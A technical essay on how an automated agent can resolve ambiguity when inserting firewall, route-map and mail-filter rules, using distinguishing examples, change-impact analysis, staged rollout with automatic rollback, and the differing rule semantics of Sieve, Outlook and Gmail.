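Distinguishing examples come from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from an incomplete description. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (2020), crediting earlier work, defines an input i as distinguishing if two programs p₁ and p₂ both fit everything the user has said so far, but p₁(i) ≠ p₂(i). When the user says what should happen to i, the answer rules out at least one of the two programs. *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) describes an early system that learned from examples with the help of a constraint solver.

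*Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Raza and colleagues, 2017) explains why showing users the finished program isn't enough. Even users who could program gained little confidence from reading it, because the code was hard to follow and they weren't sure what they wanted in cases they hadn't yet seen. Le and colleagues therefore had their tools look for the question that would best resolve the remaining ambiguity, and ask it only if the benefit passed a threshold. An agent that shows a user the edited rule list and asks "Is this right?" will probably run into the same two problems.

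*Assisted Firewall Policy Repair Using Examples and History* (Marmorstein and Kearns, 2007) presents ITVal, a tool that checks a firewall against an administrator's requirements and prints a packet that violates them. In one example, an untrusted network could reach an outside mail port because two rules were in the wrong order. ITVal printed a packet that had arrived on a network interface that only one rule mentioned, and this pointed to the misplaced rule. Marmorstein and Kearns argue that no tool can repair a firewall entirely by itself, since behaviour that is wrong on one network may be correct on another.

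With FireMason, a tool built by Hallahan and colleagues, the administrator supplies the examples. FireMason writes a rule and tries it next to the most similar existing rule. A solver then checks that every packet the example describes gets the stated action and that every other packet is treated as before. If the check fails, FireMason tries a higher position. It repaired the 11-rule list in the forum case in about a tenth of a second.

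These guarantees don't ensure that the edit matches what the user meant. If an administrator entered the SSH request as an example, FireMason would have to accept every SSH packet to 10.0.5.0/24, including those from the blocked range, so it would put N above rule 1. The request needs narrowing first, so the tool has to produce its own examples.

### Clarify, step by step

Clarify, the prototype by Mondal and colleagues, generates its examples from the candidate placements.

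1. The user describes one new rule and doesn't mention the existing list.
2. A language model classifies the request as an ACL rule or a route-map rule, and Clarify retrieves suitable instructions and worked examples.
3. GPT-4 writes the rule. In a separate call, it turns the request into a short specification: permit or deny, which addresses and labels to match, and which attributes to set.
4. The user checks the specification against the original request.
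5. Batfish, the network analysis tool, verifies that the rule meets the specification. If it doesn't, the model tries again, and after a set number of failures Clarify returns the problem to the user.
6. Batfish compares the list with the rule in two different positions and finds an input that they treat differently. Clarify shows the user this input with both outcomes, and the user picks one.

The user's check in step 4 is important because the same model writes both the rule and the specification. If the model misreads the request the same way both times, the two will agree and Batfish won't detect the mistake.

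Without step 6, the other checks would provide little evidence about placement. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) describes a prototype that checks a model's output for structural errors, blocks overly broad rules such as "allow anything to anything", and uses Batfish to test the syntax and references. N would probably pass all three checks in any position.

Mondal and colleagues demonstrate Clarify on this route map:

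- 10: deny routes that originate in network number 32
- 20: deny routes to certain listed addresses
- 30: permit routes with a local preference of 300 (a number that routers use to rank routes)

The new rule permits routes to 100.0.0.0/16 that carry the label 300:3, and sets their metric, another ranking number, to 55. Clarify's example is one such route that originates in network 32. The router accepts this route and sets its metric to 55 if the new rule is at the top of the list, but rejects it if the rule is at the bottom. Mondal and colleagues chose the first outcome, so the rule went to the top.

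If they had chosen the second, the placement would still have been ambiguous, because the new rule would have to go below rule 10 but could go above or below rule 30. A route that carries the label, has a local preference of 300 and comes from some other network would have its metric set to 55 if the new rule were above rule 30, but would keep its old metric if the new rule were below it. Clarify compares only the top and bottom positions, so it would have put the rule at the bottom without asking how to treat such a route.

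### How many questions are enough

Mondal and colleagues also describe a fuller procedure that covers the middle positions. It lists the existing rules that overlap the new one, picks the middle one, and shows the user an example that this rule and the new rule would treat differently. If the user wants the new rule to apply, it must go above the middle rule; otherwise, it must go below. Each answer eliminates half of the candidate positions, and the search continues in the other half.

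As in the placement test, k overlapping rules leave at most k + 1 behaviours. Each answer has two possible values, so m answers can tell apart at most 2ᵐ behaviours. The agent therefore needs 2ᵐ ≥ k + 1, and the smallest such number is

m = ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Three overlapping rules need at most two questions, and 100 need at most seven.

For the SSH list, the conflicting rules are 1, 3 and 4, so under the procedure the agent starts with rule 3 and asks about the database hosts. If the answer is no, one question is enough, because only rule 4 is left and the request already shows that N should take precedence over it.

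The search needs so few questions because it infers some of the user's answers. If N belongs below rule 3, it is also below rule 1, so the procedure leaves the blocked range blocked. That is wrong for the contractor in the earlier example, who needs SSH from the blocked range to the ordinary servers while the databases stay closed. The user would correctly answer "no" to the database question, and that answer would keep the contractor locked out.

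To rule this out, the agent would have to ask about every conflict separately, which could take 100 questions instead of seven. With two or three conflicts, asking about each may be worthwhile. With more, the agent can run the short search and then state what it inferred, for instance "this also keeps 203.0.113.0/24 blocked", so the user can object.

### What the evaluation measured

Mondal and colleagues built configurations for three routers from scratch to meet goals such as keeping two internet providers from reaching each other through the network.

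| Router | Route maps | Model calls | Questions to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| R1 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| R2 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 33 | 17 |

The user answered only about 1.2 questions per route map. But the prototype compares just two positions, so the evaluation didn't test the halving search. The evaluation also measured the number of questions, but not whether people answer them correctly. The paper calls the work "only a toy demonstration" and says much more experience with real operators is needed.

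The paper first appeared in July 2025 and was published that November with the same figures and the same limit of two positions. Both versions argue that symbolic tools, not the language model, should find the examples, because by that stage the inputs have an exact meaning and the goal is precise. A model newer than GPT-4 wouldn't change that argument much, since a solver can also prove that no distinguishing example remains, at which point the agent can stop asking.

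### Xumi's single broad answer

Xumi, the system by Ding and colleagues, shows operators all the conflicting traffic at once and takes a single reply in ordinary language. Suppose it shows the conflicts with N and the operator replies "protect the databases and the blocked range". Xumi would then add two protecting rules above N:

1. Deny TCP from 203.0.113.0/24 to 10.0.5.0/24, port 22.
2. Deny TCP from anywhere to 10.0.5.128/25, port 22.
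3. N: permit TCP from anywhere to 10.0.5.0/24, port 22.
4. The four original rules, in their old order.

This list treats every packet as the original list would with N between rules 3 and 4, but it has two more rules, which can cause trouble later. If the company stops blocking 203.0.113.0/24 and deletes the old rule, the new rule 1 will still block SSH from that range.

In return, protecting rules can handle cases like the contractor's, and one answer can settle many conflicts. When Ding and colleagues had Xumi process 20 requests at a time in a simulated cloud network with 171 routers, it found conflicts in 183 ACLs, which is more than anyone would want to answer questions about one by one.

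However, a language model has to interpret a broad answer and can misread it. With GPT-4o, Xumi interpreted 98.5% of requests correctly at the first attempt on a small campus network, 90% on the cloud network and 36% on a network six times larger. These figures include requests to protect traffic. Operators' corrections fixed all the errors within three rounds. Ding and colleagues chose what to protect at random in their deployment tests, so they don't show how well people make that choice.

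Overlooking something is also riskier with Xumi. An operator who skims a long list and forgets the databases will open access to them, whereas an agent that asks about the databases and gets no reply knows the question is unanswered. An agent could accept broad answers but reverse Xumi's default, so that disputed traffic keeps its current treatment unless the user names it.

A third option is a multiple-choice question about groups of inputs. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, built a tool, Socrates, that describes a situation and offers up to four outcomes, each of which fits a different set of candidate programs. They rate a question by the share of candidates that it is certain to eliminate:

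1 − (candidates left after the least helpful answer ÷ all candidates).

Three behaviours remain for the SSH request. A "yes" to the database question leaves two of them, so that question scores 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A question with one option for each behaviour scores 2/3 and settles the matter at once:

> Besides the ordinary servers, what should the new SSH rule open?
>
> a. Nothing else.
>
> b. The database hosts (10.0.5.128/25), but not to the blocked range (203.0.113.0/24).
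>
> c. The database hosts, with all the servers also open to the blocked range.
>
> d. Something else.

The last option lets the user raise the contractor's case. Barnaby and colleagues report that users answered Socrates's questions 38% more accurately than questions from earlier methods, which asked them to label concrete inputs. Their tasks involved tables, structured data and images, so the gain may differ for firewalls. Still, for a handful of conflicts, a question like this with a concrete connection beside each option looks best. For dozens, a broad answer is more practical, and the agent can check its interpretation with a few distinguishing examples.

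### Answers that don't settle the placement

"Should SSH work for the databases and the blocked range?" combines two questions, so a "no" could reject either part. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), which studies how language models resolve ambiguity, requires each stated preference to settle a separate aspect of the task, either alone or given earlier answers. The multiple-choice question avoids the problem because each option describes a complete outcome.

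An example can also mislead if it isn't typical of its group. If 10.0.5.200 is a test database, the user may say yes, and the agent will then open SSH to the production databases too. The question should therefore name the whole group, as the first SSH question does, and use a host that the user will recognise. Solvers tend to return arbitrary examples. The route that Clarify shows has eight attributes, including a next hop of 0.0.0.1, but only three affect the choice, so the agent should leave out the rest.

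Users sometimes give contradictory answers, so FireMason checks for inconsistent examples before it changes anything. Two examples are inconsistent if one packet could fit both and they specify different actions. Suppose the user says that nobody may log in to the databases, and later that the contractor may log in to every server. The agent should show the user an SSH connection from 203.0.113.9 to 10.0.5.200, which fits both statements, and ask which statement should apply. Answers can also be consistent even though no single position for the rule satisfies them all, as in the contractor's original request. Since the user has made no mistake in that case, the agent should add a protecting rule instead of asking again.

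An agent should treat "I don't mind" and "I don't know" differently. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* accepts any reasonable assumption about an aspect the user doesn't care about, so after "I don't mind" the agent can leave the disputed traffic as it is. A user who doesn't know may still care a great deal about the result, as did the people Le and colleagues found to be unsure about unseen cases. The agent should then put the same example to someone who does know.

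It should do the same if the user has a clear answer but no authority over the other rule, as when a developer wants N to override rule 3. Xumi doesn't cover this case because Ding and colleagues assume that the people concerned have already negotiated new requests. An example makes the negotiation easier because the database team can judge "SSH from 198.51.100.7 to 10.0.5.200" without reading the rule list.

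### Recording the answer

Bilal and colleagues recommend that an agent save the answers in its record of the request before it generates any edit. A copy should also go beside the rule, where the next editor will see it:

```
# Allow SSH to 10.0.5.0/24 (ticket 4821).
# Keep below "protect databases" and above "deny everything".
# The database team confirmed on 5 December 2026 that SSH
# to 10.0.5.128/25 must stay closed.
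```

The comment refers to the other rules by name because their numbers will change. It also records who decided and when, so a later editor can tell whether the decision still applies.

A comment only helps people and agents that read it, so the agent should save each example as a test too. On a Linux firewall that holds the same list, the tests could look like this in ITVal's notation:

```
ASSERT (FROM 203.0.113.* AND FOR TCP 22)
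  SUBSET OF DROPPED FORWARD;
ASSERT (TO 10.0.5.200 AND FOR TCP 22)
  SUBSET OF DROPPED FORWARD;
ASSERT (FROM 198.51.100.7 AND TO 10.0.5.20 AND FOR TCP 22)
  SUBSET OF ACCEPTED FORWARD;
```

The first test requires the firewall to drop all SSH packets from the blocked range, and the second does the same for SSH to one database host. The third requires it to accept an ordinary login. The first two tests will fail if someone later moves N to the top, and the third will fail if N is moved to the end. All three pass only with N between rules 3 and 4. If the database team changes its mind, the editor should update the comment and the second test together, or the next agent will find conflicting records.

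## Making the edit and checking that nothing else changed

If the user answers that the new SSH rule should open only the ordinary servers, N belongs between rules 3 and 4. Before the edit takes effect, the agent should compare how the list treats traffic with and without N.

### When an edit is acceptable

Let before(x) and after(x) be what the list does with input x before and after the edit. The inputs whose treatment changed are

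D = {x : before(x) ≠ after(x)}.

Let C be the set of inputs whose treatment the user confirmed should change, and let D be the set whose treatment the edit changed. The edit is acceptable if D = C. If D includes inputs outside C, the edit has made collateral changes, and if D leaves out any input in C, the edit does too little. In a route map, where a route can end up with many different attributes, the agent also has to check that each input in C got the right attributes.

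In the example, C is all SSH traffic from outside 203.0.113.0/24 to the ordinary servers, 10.0.5.0/25.

| Position of N | SSH connections that change from denied to permitted | Collateral changes | Confirmed but unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between rules 3 and 4 | From outside the blocked range to the ordinary servers | None | None |
| Above rule 1 | From anywhere to any server | From the blocked range to any server, and from elsewhere to the database hosts | None |
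| Below rule 4 | None | None | All of C |

Putting N at the top opens 2⁴⁰ connections, or about 1.1 trillion, counting each pair of source and destination addresses as one connection. The user confirmed 2³⁹ − 2¹⁵ of them, so slightly more than half of the changes are collateral. A test login from an ordinary address to 10.0.5.20 would succeed with N in either of the first two positions, so the result wouldn't show which position N is in.

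### Tools that list the differences

*Firewall policy change-impact analysis* (Liu, 2012) describes algorithms that calculate the exact effect of a proposed change to a firewall policy before an administrator commits it. If A is the set of packets the list permits before the edit and A′ the set it permits afterwards, the newly permitted packets are A′ − A and the newly blocked ones are A − A′. An agent can calculate both with the set methods it used to find overlaps. Liu tested the algorithms on real and synthetic firewalls and notes that they also work for router ACLs. The algorithms don't determine whether anyone wanted the changes, so the agent still has to compare the result with C.

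In *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (2005), Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues did the same for policies that govern who may use which data. Their tool, Margrave, represents each policy as a decision diagram that ends in "permit", "deny" or "not applicable", and summarises the requests that two versions treat differently. In their example, a university adds teaching assistants to its grading policy and carelessly gives them the same rights as professors. Margrave finds eight changes that grant access. Four involve final grades, which the new role should not affect, so an attentive administrator would notice the mistake even without a written formal requirement.

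Margrave covers only part of XACML, the policy language it reads. For example, it leaves out complex conditions. The reader also has to notice what the listed changes imply. When the university lets professors' relatives take courses, some of the listed changes involve people who are professors themselves. Fisler and colleagues write only that this would "hopefully" lead the reader to think of two married professors.

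For network filters, an agent can use Batfish, whose `compareFilters` query finds pairs of lines, one from each version, that treat the same traffic differently. The query covers every possible packet, so an empty result guarantees that the two versions are equivalent. Batfish's *Safely refactoring ACLs and firewall rules* runs it on an ACL that an engineer shortened from 88 lines to 42, and it returns three pairs. One is intended, because the engineer removed a connection that was no longer in use. The other two come from a mistake that few reviewers would spot by reading. The engineer merged 218.67.71.0/24 and 218.67.72.0/24 into 218.67.71.0/23, but that block runs from 218.67.70.0 to 218.67.71.255, so the new rule wrongly denies 218.67.70.0/24 and fails to deny 218.67.72.0/24. Only replies to pings are affected, since the last line of the ACL denies the rest anyway.

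For the SSH edit, `compareFilters` would return one pair if N is between rules 3 and 4, because N now permits packets that rule 4 denied. With N at the top, it would return three pairs, because N would also permit packets that rules 1 and 3 denied. The agent has to check which packets each pair covers, because the number of pairs can be right even when the edit is wrong. If the agent had forgotten to restrict N to port 22, the correct position would still give a single pair, N and rule 4, although N would open every port on the ordinary servers.

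According to Batfish's *Differential Questions*, `compareFilters` matches filters by name and reports only changes between permit and deny. If an engineer splits one ACL into several with new names, `compareFilters` has nothing to compare them with. In the refactoring example, a different query showed that such a split had removed protection against one untrusted block of addresses.

A filter is also only one part of a network. In *Differential Network Analysis*, Zhang, Gember-Jacobson and colleagues ask which pairs of machines could reach each other before a change but not after it. A similar query in Batfish returns examples of traffic that gets through only before or only after the change, but it won't show traffic that still arrives by a different path. Red Hat's *Identifying the differences in allowed connections between project versions* describes a report for Kubernetes-style clusters,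 where network policies control which programs may communicate. The report lists each allowed connection that an edit added, removed or changed.

For route maps, the agent can use Batfish to run sample announcements through a policy without access to a router. Running the same samples through the old and new versions shows which ones are now handled differently, but it doesn't test announcements the agent didn't think to include. A symbolic comparison, like the one Clarify uses to find its examples, covers those too.

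All these tools work on a model of the device. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, count the model's fidelity to the device among the main challenges they met in real networks. The agent should therefore also test a few connections on the real device after the edit.

### Stating in advance what must stay the same

A complete list of differences can be too long to read. *Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports that changes to one cloud provider's backbone network altered the paths of between tens and over 10,000 groups of traffic. An experienced engineer can check only tens of groups a day.

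Their tool, Rela, has the engineer state the intended change first, and then reports only what violates it. A specification describes which paths should change and how, and ends with a clause that requires everything else to stay the same. In plain words, a specification of this kind for the SSH request would be:

```
SSH from outside 203.0.113.0/24 to 10.0.5.0/25:
  denied before, permitted after
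Everything else:
  same as before
```

This is the condition D = C in another form. The last clause also protects traffic that neither the user nor the agent knows about. Without comparing the old and new rule lists, the agent would have to write out the correct treatment of all other traffic.

Xu and colleagues give an example in which engineers wanted to stop traffic between two regions from passing through a third. This took them four attempts over three weeks:

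1. The first edit had no effect on that traffic, because routers in the third region announced the routes with a higher preference.
2. The second edit moved the traffic, but a typing error diverted other traffic too. The engineers found the diverted traffic among 46 groups of differences. They overlooked that the traffic they had meant to move was re-entering the third region further along.
3. The third edit corrected the typing error, and the engineers then noticed the remaining problem.
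4. The fourth edit worked.

Both attempts did too little, and the second also caused collateral changes. Xu and colleagues ran the second attempt through Rela, which reported both faults at once: 15 violations of the intended change and 24 of the "everything else" clause.

They then wrote specifications for all the high-risk changes that the provider's technical committee had reviewed over about seven months. Rela could fully express the intended effect on traffic in 97% of them, and 93% needed fewer than ten terms. Half needed only one term, "no change", because the engineers were reorganising the configuration without meaning to affect traffic. An agent that tidies a rule list also means to leave its effect unchanged. These counts leave out the extra terms needed to allow harmless side effects, so specifications in daily use would be somewhat longer.

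Rela can't limit how many paths a flow may take, and it doesn't cover firewalls that track connections. The filters that Xu and colleagues describe select traffic by address, not port, so they couldn't single out SSH. Their evaluation also started from traffic that crossed the network in the previous hour, which is sensible for spotting congestion but risky for access control. If nobody had tried to log in to the databases during that hour, the check could miss the opening that N creates at the top. For an access list, the agent should write a specification like the one above and test it with a comparison that covers all possible packets.

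### Why a text diff is weak evidence

The text diff for the SSH edit is one added line, and that line is the same whether N is in the right place or at the top. To tell whether the placement is right, a reviewer has to know what the surrounding rules do.

Vatsa and colleagues measured how well people review changes this way. Their participants were 41 graduate students and current or former software engineers, who rated their experience with AWS at about 3 out of 5 on average. Each participant first worked from the raw text of AWS access policies, then repeated the tasks with PolicySummarizer, a tool that describes what a policy allows. One task was to find everything that an overly broad policy allowed. The other was to compare two policies and list any paths to stored files that had become accessible or inaccessible. The two policies were worded differently but equivalent, so the correct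 answer was that nothing had changed.

| Sub-task | Correct with raw text | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy allows | 61.0% | 100% |
| Name one allowed path outside the intended folder | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| List paths that became accessible | 43.9% | 95.1% |
| List paths that became inaccessible | 39.0% | 92.7% |

All the improvements except the one in the second row were statistically significant. Since everyone used the raw text first, some of the gain must come from seeing the policies twice. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have raised the last figure from 39% to about 70%, so the remaining effect is still large. A more important limit is that nothing had changed between the two policies in the comparison task. The task therefore shows that people often see nonexistent changes in a text diff, but not how often they miss real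 ones, which is the greater danger with a misplaced rule.

PolicySummarizer calculates the requests that only one of the two policies allows and expresses them as an exact but often unreadable text pattern. A language model then simplifies the pattern, and the tool measures how closely the two versions agree. In tests on 340 policy pairs where the second policy allowed something new, the simplified pattern matched the exact one perfectly in 87.6% of cases and had no or almost no overlap with it in 7.4%. If the agreement is below a threshold the user sets, the tool falls back on the exact pattern. Vatsa and colleagues recommend requiring perfect agreement for reviews where mistakes have serious consequences. An agent reporting an edit should likewise calculate the difference before describing it, then check the description against the calculation.

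#### The route leak of January 2026

A harmless-looking diff caused Cloudflare's route leak of 22 January 2026. The company's automation deleted the list of Bogotá addresses from several rules, leaving some of them with only a condition that matched every internal route.

According to Herdes and Strickx, someone merged the change into the automation code at 19:52 UTC, and the automation ran on a single router in Miami at 20:25. The network team began to investigate at 20:40. At 20:50 an operator reversed the edit by hand and paused the automation on that router, so that it couldn't apply the same edit again. The faulty change stayed in the code until 21:47.

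The leak congested the link between Miami and Atlanta. At the peak, Cloudflare's router also discarded about 12 gigabits per second of other networks' traffic, which had reached it only because of the leaked routes.

In the acceptance condition, C was the withdrawal of the Bogotá routes, and D included many new announcements. The edit may also have failed the other half of the acceptance condition, since the one condition left in the policy presumably still matched the Bogotá routes. Cloudflare plans to check automatically for "empty or erroneous policy terms". A check only for empty conditions would have missed this case, because one condition was left.

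### From a draft to the live list

In their survey, Bilal and colleagues distinguish the authority to propose a change from the authority to carry it out, which allows for an agent that can draft an edit but not apply it. Some commercial products already work this way. Cato Networks' *Using Ask AI to Create Internet Firewall Rules* describes an assistant that suggests a firewall rule in a chat. If the administrator approves, the assistant adds the rule to a draft of the policy, which doesn't affect traffic until someone publishes it.

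Cato Networks' assistant puts new rules at the end by default, so that they are less likely to interfere with existing ones. But a broader rule above may then shadow the new one, so Cato tells administrators to check the placement before publishing. The check would be easier if the draft included the new rule's calculated effect, for example "this rule changes nothing, because rule 4 already denies all the traffic it matches".

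A safe sequence for an agent with permission to apply edits is:

1. Read the live list again and record its exact contents.
2. Make the smallest edit that works, and save it as a draft.
3. Calculate D for the draft and compare it with C.
4. Check that the live list hasn't changed since step 1. If it has, start again.
5. Activate the edit on a few devices, including at least one of every type, with a timer that restores the old list.
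6. Test the result over new connections, and cancel the timer only if every test passes.
7. Continue with the remaining devices.

The smallest edit for the SSH request is one inserted line. If the agent regenerates the whole file instead, it may drop comments or reorder other rules, and a reviewer has far more to read.

#### Simultaneous edits and renumbering

Step 4 matters because commands often refer to positions. On a Linux firewall, the agent would insert N as rule number 4, which pushes the final deny down to number 5. If a colleague adds an unrelated rule at the top just before that, the rule that protects the databases becomes number 4. The same command then puts N above it and opens the databases, even though the agent analyzed the earlier list correctly. Ideally the system rejects the edit if the list has changed. Otherwise the agent should lock the list, or at least repeat the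 comparison right after the edit.

Sequence numbers reduce this risk, because a colleague's new entry doesn't change the numbers of the others. If the four rules are numbered 10, 20, 30 and 40, N can be 35. If no number is free between two rules, someone has to renumber the list first. The agent should do this as a separate edit, for which C is empty, and confirm that D is empty too. It should also search for scripts and tickets that refer to the old numbers, because a script that deletes "entry 30" will remove a different rule after the renumbering.

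#### Unsafe states along the way

An edit with several steps can be unsafe partway through even if the final list is safe. Bilal and colleagues point out that finding a good configuration is only part of the work, because deploying it can cause temporary violations.

In the contractor's case, the final list begins with P, which keeps SSH to the databases closed, and N, which opens SSH to the other servers. The agent should insert P first, because inserting N first would leave the databases open until P is in place. When the agent moves a deny rule, it should add the new copy before deleting the old one. When it moves a permit down past a deny, it should delete the old copy first, because traffic that the deny should block stays open until that copy is gone. This briefly interrupts the permit's other traffic. Loading the complete new list in one step, as `iptables-restore` does for each table,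 is better still, because no packet is checked against a half-finished list.

#### Rollout and automatic rollback

A staged rollout is informative only if the first stage resembles the rest. In Cloudflare's June 2022 outage, the early locations all had the older design, so they couldn't reveal the fault. An agent should group devices by model, software version and the lists they use, and include one from each group in the first stage. Starting small also limits the damage, although in January 2026 a single router disrupted other companies' networks.

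The timer protects against lockout. On Juniper routers, the `commit confirmed` command restores the previous configuration after ten minutes by default unless someone confirms the new one. `iptables-apply` does something similar on Linux. The timer has to run on the device because an agent cut off by its own edit can't send a command to undo it. The agent can't send the confirmation either, so the device restores the old list when the time runs out.

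This works only if the confirmation depends on real tests. An agent that confirms over its existing session may not learn whether the edit works, since many firewalls don't apply new rules to connections that are already open. For the SSH edit, the agent should use new connections to repeat the three tests it saved with the user's answers. It should also check that web connections to 10.0.5.200 still succeed and that the administrator can still log in to the router.

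A ten-minute timer tied to a check of the announced routes would have ended the January 2026 leak at about 20:35, 15 minutes before the operator did.

Restoring an old list may erase an edit that a colleague has made in the meantime. The agent should ask others to hold their edits while the timer runs, and compare the restored list with the copy from step 1. It should also pause any automation that could reapply the faulty version, as Cloudflare's operator did in Miami.

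## Mail filters, where several rules can act on one message

Several mail rules can act on the same message, whereas in a firewall one rule normally decides what happens to each packet. One mail rule may file the message in a folder, another may flag it and a third may forward it, and all three can take effect. Before an agent adds a mail rule, it has to find out both the order in which the rules run and how their actions combine.

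### How the actions combine

Sieve is a standard language for mail filters on servers. *Sieve* (Guenther and Showalter, 2008) defines four basic actions: `keep` leaves a message in the main mailbox, `fileinto` puts it in a named folder, `redirect` sends it to another address and `discard` throws it away. If a script does none of these, the server keeps the message. Guenther and Showalter call this the "implicit keep" and included it because people tend to miss cases when they write filters.

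`discard` is weaker than its name suggests. It cancels the implicit keep and does nothing else, so it can't undo another action. Here is a script with two rules:

```
require "fileinto";
if header :contains "subject" "newsletter" {
  fileinto "Newsletters";
}
if address :domain :is "from" "old.example" {
  discard;
}
```

A newsletter from old.example goes to the Newsletters folder whichever of the two rules comes first. It is discarded only if the discard rule comes first and ends with `stop`, which ends the script.

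Outlook rules on a Microsoft Exchange server combine differently. If several rules move the same message, Microsoft specifies that the server should make a copy for each rule and then delete the original. *Message rules*, part of the documentation for the compatible mail server grommunio, reports that three matching move rules on Exchange 2019 produced three messages. Microsoft's *New-InboxRule* explains that the usual "delete" action also moves the message, to the Deleted Items folder. A message that one rule files and another deletes should therefore end up in both folders. Permanent deletion is a separate action, after which the server runs only out-of-office rules on the message.

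Microsoft's *Stop processing more rules in Outlook* describes one rule that files messages about "Wedding plans" in a folder and another that deletes messages with attachments. It recommends the "Stop processing more rules" option on the first rule, so that a wedding message with an attachment isn't deleted. It doesn't mention that, without the option, a copy should still reach the folder.

In Gmail, almost every action adds or removes a label. According to Google's *Manage Gmail filters*, deleting a message adds the label TRASH, and archiving it removes INBOX. If one filter adds a star and another archives the message, their order doesn't matter. It could matter if one filter adds IMPORTANT and another removes it, but Google doesn't explain what happens then.

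| System | Ending the search early | Changing the order |
|---|---|---|
| Sieve | `stop`, or an `if`/`elsif` chain, which runs at most one block | Edit the script |
| Outlook | "Stop processing more rules" | Arrows in the settings, or a sequence number |
| Gmail | No option | No option |

The last row follows from Google's *REST Resource*, which gives a filter an ID, criteria and an action, but no position. In 2009 the blog Consuming Experience complained that users couldn't easily control the order of their filters. Programs can't edit a Gmail filter, so an agent has to create a new one and delete the old one.

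According to *Prioritization*, from the mail provider GMX, when two rules contradict each other, the one with higher priority applies. If the first rule deletes a message and the second would move it to a folder, the message never reaches that folder.

### An example: the manager's newsletter

Suppose a user has two rules:

- A: if the subject contains "newsletter", move the message to Newsletters.
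- B: if the message is from dana@old.example, the user's manager, flag it.

The company has mostly stopped using the domain old.example, and the user asks an agent to "delete everything from old.example". The agent writes rule C to do that. But Dana still sends a monthly team newsletter from an old.example address, and the newsletter matches all three rules.

| Order | Sieve, no stop | Outlook, no stop | Either system, stop on every rule |
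|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Newsletters | Newsletters and Deleted Items | Newsletters, without a flag |
| A, C, B | Newsletters | Newsletters and Deleted Items | Newsletters, without a flag |
| B, A, C | Newsletters | Newsletters and Deleted Items | Inbox, flagged |
| B, C, A | Newsletters | Newsletters and Deleted Items | Inbox, flagged |
| C, A, B | Newsletters | Newsletters and Deleted Items | Deleted |
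| C, B, A | Newsletters | Newsletters and Deleted Items | Deleted |

If every rule has a stop, only the first matching rule acts. Without stops, the order doesn't affect where the message goes, but it may affect the flag. According to grommunio, Exchange 2019 moves a message by copying it and scheduling the original for deletion. If B runs after A, it may flag the original, and the flag would be lost when the original is deleted.

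An agent has to read the stop setting on every rule, because the defaults vary. According to Microsoft, Outlook on the web turns the setting on for each new rule, but users of new Outlook for Windows have to turn it on themselves.

Suppose the list is in Outlook, in the order A, B, and neither rule has a stop. The agent can put C in three positions, with or without a stop, which gives six candidates. Only C at the top with a stop removes the newsletter completely. The other five leave one copy in Newsletters and another in Deleted Items, which probably nobody wants.

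None of the six simply keeps the newsletter. The agent could add a stop to A, but B would then no longer flag Dana's newsletters. Moving B to the top would restore the flag, but C would still delete her other mail. An exception in C, "unless the message is from dana@old.example", would keep C from deleting any of her mail and leave A and B unchanged. Gmail filters have no positions or stops, so the agent would have to write the exception into the filter's criteria.

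### Requests about old mail

If the user had asked to "delete mail older than 1 January 2025", a new rule would probably do nothing. Sieve scripts and Exchange's server rules run when a message is delivered, and a newly delivered message won't match. "Older than a year" is harder still, because the limit moves every day. Microsoft's *How do Exchange Server rules work?* (2007) explains that server rules compare a message only with fixed values, not with the current time.

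The request calls for a one-off search of stored mail, or a scheduled job if the limit changes over time. Rule order doesn't matter in a search, but the search can still match messages that other rules have filed or flagged. The user may not have been thinking of the old newsletters in their folder or Dana's old flagged messages, so the agent should count the messages in each group before deleting any.

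### Rules that the agent can't see

Some Outlook rules run on the server. Others, called client-side rules, run on the user's computer and only while classic Outlook is open. Microsoft's *Edit or fix a broken rule in Outlook* lists flagging for follow-up among the actions that make a rule client-side, so B would be client-side in classic Outlook. New Outlook doesn't support client-side rules. If one carries over from classic Outlook, new Outlook shows only a notice that the rule can't be viewed or edited. Office Watch's *Which New Outlook Rules Features are Missing* confirms that Microsoft dropped the flagging action. In new Outlook, B would need a different action, such as marking Dana's messages as important.

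Client-side rules also complicate the order. According to Slipstick, a help site for Outlook users, the server runs the rules it can when a message arrives. B is a client-side rule, so it runs only when classic Outlook is open. A could therefore move a newsletter before B runs, even if B is higher in the list, so the agent should test whether B still flags it.

An agent can delete an existing rule by adding a new one. Microsoft warns that creating or changing a rule through Exchange's command line removes client-side rules that Outlook has disabled, and elsewhere on the same page it extends the warning to all client-side rules. A confirmation prompt appears first, but it is hidden by the `-Force` option, which an agent running unattended may well use. The agent should export the full list from classic Outlook beforehand, or ask the user to do so, and check afterwards that every rule is still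 there.

### Comparing final states

The ambiguity test for firewalls compares decisions, but for mail the agent has to compare final states. The final state of a message is every copy that exists after all the rules have run, with its folder, labels and flags, plus every address the server forwarded the message to. A request is ambiguous if two edits fit it but leave some message in different final states.

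On a firewall, two overlapping rules with different actions always conflict, but two such mail rules may not. A message can be both filed and flagged, so A and B conflict only if a stop or a lost flag prevents one of them from taking effect.

The agent can find out which mail rules actually collide by replaying past mail. Comparing the rules' conditions, as it does for address ranges, would be nearly useless, because almost any sender can write almost any subject line, and so nearly all mail rules overlap in principle. To replay the mail, the agent takes the messages from the last year, works out the final state of each with and without the new rule, and lists the differences. It should do this on a copy of the data, because Outlook's command for running rules on existing messages would move the originals.

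Gmail makes part of this easy, because filters accept the same queries as the search box. Google's *Create rules to filter your emails* suggests running the search first to see which messages it finds. The agent can search for the criteria of A and C together to find past messages that match both.

A replay can also reveal a condition that is broader than its author thought. Microsoft's 2007 article describes users who create a rule for mail "from" their team's distribution list. The rule catches everything any team member sends, but most of these users wanted only the mail sent to the list.

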